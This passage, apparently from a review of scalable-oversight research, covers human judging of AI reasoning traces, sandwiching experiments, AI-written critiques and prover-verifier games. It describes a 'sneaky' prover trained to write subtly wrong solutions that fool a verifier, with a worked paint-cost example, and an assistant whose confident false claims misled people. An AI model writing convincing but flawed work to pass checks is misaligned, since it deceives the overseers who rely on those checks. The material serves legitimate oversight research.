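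The drop with the full trace is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, for that condition. They also hid its final answer behind a button that participants didn't have to press. The two models did equally well on the ten questions, but gpt-oss-20b may have explained its answers less clearly or given less useful replies to follow-up questions. The study can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of reading more reasoning.

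In the full-trace condition, 35 per cent of participants wrote that the chatbot was their main source of answers, compared with 28 per cent in the summary condition. Anyone who copied all of the chatbot's answers would have scored 5. About a tenth of the full-trace group found the reasoning a burden, and some asked the chatbot to shorten it.

In all three conditions, people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Confidence was much more informative among the human judges of debates in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. Participants who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more, even after the researchers accounted for trust. The researchers suggest that people mistake a pleasant, fluent exchange for their own good performance. But participants rated the chatbot after finishing the questions, so those who thought they had done well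 may have liked it more for that reason.

Ratings of how easy reasoning is to read can't replace measurements of accuracy. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people rated DeepSeek-R1's raw traces as harder to understand and more mentally demanding than summaries of them. Participants in the marking study also rated full traces least helpful and one-sided arguments most helpful, but they marked no worse with the traces.

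### Questioning an unreliable assistant

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues let participants decide what to ask the model. They used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, which requires a model more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. Participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and experts check the results only at the end. In this experiment, an answer key replaced the experts.

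The two tasks were MMLU, whose exam questions often require specialist knowledge, and the QuALITY reading test with a five-minute limit, which is too short to read a story of about 5,000 words. Participants answered 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model and then a different 100 without it.

| Who answered | MMLU (%) | Timed QuALITY (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
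| Assistant alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Assistant, using the best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the assistant | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Confidence-weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the assistant scored about ten points higher than the assistant's best result on its own. They learned to trust it on single facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. On MMLU, they often asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation between questions, which exposed inconsistencies. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story for them. Both methods gave them evidence that a single reasoning trace might not have contained, even if they had read all of it.

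The assistant also raised people's average confidence from 54 to 80 per cent on MMLU and from 38 to 75 per cent on QuALITY, but this confidence was sometimes misplaced. When the four people's combined vote was at maximum confidence, it was right 81 per cent of the time on MMLU and 88 per cent on QuALITY. Some participants accepted false claims that the assistant stated confidently, because they lacked the knowledge to check them. The vote may have helped more on QuALITY because people could check the assistant's claims against the story.

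The experiment was a proof of concept. The results cover only four people per task, because the researchers excluded one participant from each task who had done very well alone (84 and 89 per cent). Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which strategies worked. A real overseer wouldn't have that feedback. Today's models are far more capable than the assistant in the experiment, and their mistakes may be more consistent and therefore harder to expose by asking again.

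People can also get help from a model that looks for errors. According to OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), evaluators found flaws in summaries much more often when they saw a model's critiques, though they may also have raised more false alarms.

### Training a model to write solutions that others can check

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, left the amount of access unchanged, since the judge always read the complete solution, and changed how the model wrote it. They trained a large model, the prover, to write solutions to school arithmetic problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. Both came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute. Each round has two stages:

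1. The verifier learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
2. The prover learns to write solutions in two roles. In the "helpful" role it should write correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in the "sneaky" role it should write incorrect ones that the verifier scores highly.

In the next round, the verifier also trains on the new solutions, so a trick that fooled it once is less likely to work again.

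The prover's reward depends on *V*′, the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role:

- If *V*′ is above 0 and the solution is correct or incorrect as the role requires, the reward is *V*′.
- If *V*′ is above 0 but the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −*V*′.
- If *V*′ is 0 or below, the reward is −1.

A helpful solution that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if it is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. A correct solution that scores below average earns −1. This penalty pushes the prover to write solutions the verifier can follow.

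The sneaky solutions became subtler over the rounds. Early ones contained several obvious mistakes. A later one calculates the cost of painting 1,150 square feet when a gallon of paint covers 400. It adds up the area correctly but divides 1,150 by 400 to get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it includes the cost of four gallons instead of three. Every later step follows correctly from that one wrong number, as in the ball problem.

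In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues tested whether people benefited too. They gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to mark each solution and collected 15,983 verdicts. Each person saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. The prover was most accurate when the researchers trained it only to get the right answer, but it began solving each problem in several ways and eventually wrote largely unintelligible text. People made nearly twice as many errors on these solutions as on less optimised ones.

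After training with the verifier, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy for people to grade correctly as those it wrote before training. But its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did with training for right answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this lost accuracy a "legibility tax".

People had only 45 seconds, so length may have been part of the difficulty with the less legible solutions, but it is unlikely to explain the results on its own. In a published example, the original model works out a man's age in two short lines, while the model trained with the verifier takes several lines to state each known age and each multiplication.

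The contractors could probably have solved most of these problems with more time. The experiment therefore shows that clearer writing helps people who are short of time, but it gives less evidence about people who lack the knowledge to check a step.

The evidence on how people handle the sneaky solutions is weaker. In a pilot with ten contractors and a one-minute limit, accuracy on these solutions fell over the rounds but stayed fairly high. The contractors saw the rounds in order over a month, so learning or tiredness may have affected the results, and the researchers call the pilot potentially flawed.

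The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's compute. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable and produced poor solutions. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it did not become harder to fool over the rounds, and the prover's solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out that badly chosen training settings caused both failures.

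Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose avoiding the tax by training one model to solve problems and a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a checkable form. The judge then reads a rewritten version of the reasoning, which carries some of the risks of a summary. If the translator replaced the solver's mistaken "two thirds" with "two fifths" in the ball problem without noting the change, the judge would see a sound step instead of the mistake.

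### People compared with model judges

People and models seem to find some of the same things hard. Kirchner and colleagues were surprised that training a model to satisfy a small verifier also made its solutions easier for people to mark. Both people and models can also trust a convincing explanation too much. Palod and colleagues report that a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong answers.

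The size of the effect is much harder to compare between people and weak models. Qwen3-8B flagged most of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers to factual questions before it read the reasoning, and hardly any afterwards. In the marking study, people rejected about 46 per cent of wrong answers whether or not they saw the reasoning. But the questions, models and style of reasoning all differed, and without the reasoning, people rejected fewer wrong answers than Qwen3-8B did. Researchers would need to give people and weak models the same answers at the same disclosure levels to find out whether people resist fluent reasoning better.

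People's scores for solving problems with a chatbot's help don't show how accurately they judge its answers. On the ten LSAT-style questions, someone who could tell perfectly whether the chatbot was right, but couldn't solve any question themselves, would accept its five right answers and reject its five wrong ones. If each question had five options, guessing among the remaining four would add 1.25 right answers on average, for a total of 6.25. People who saw only the chatbot's answers scored almost the same, 6.18. But someone who ignored the chatbot and solved 62 per cent of the questions alone would also score about that.
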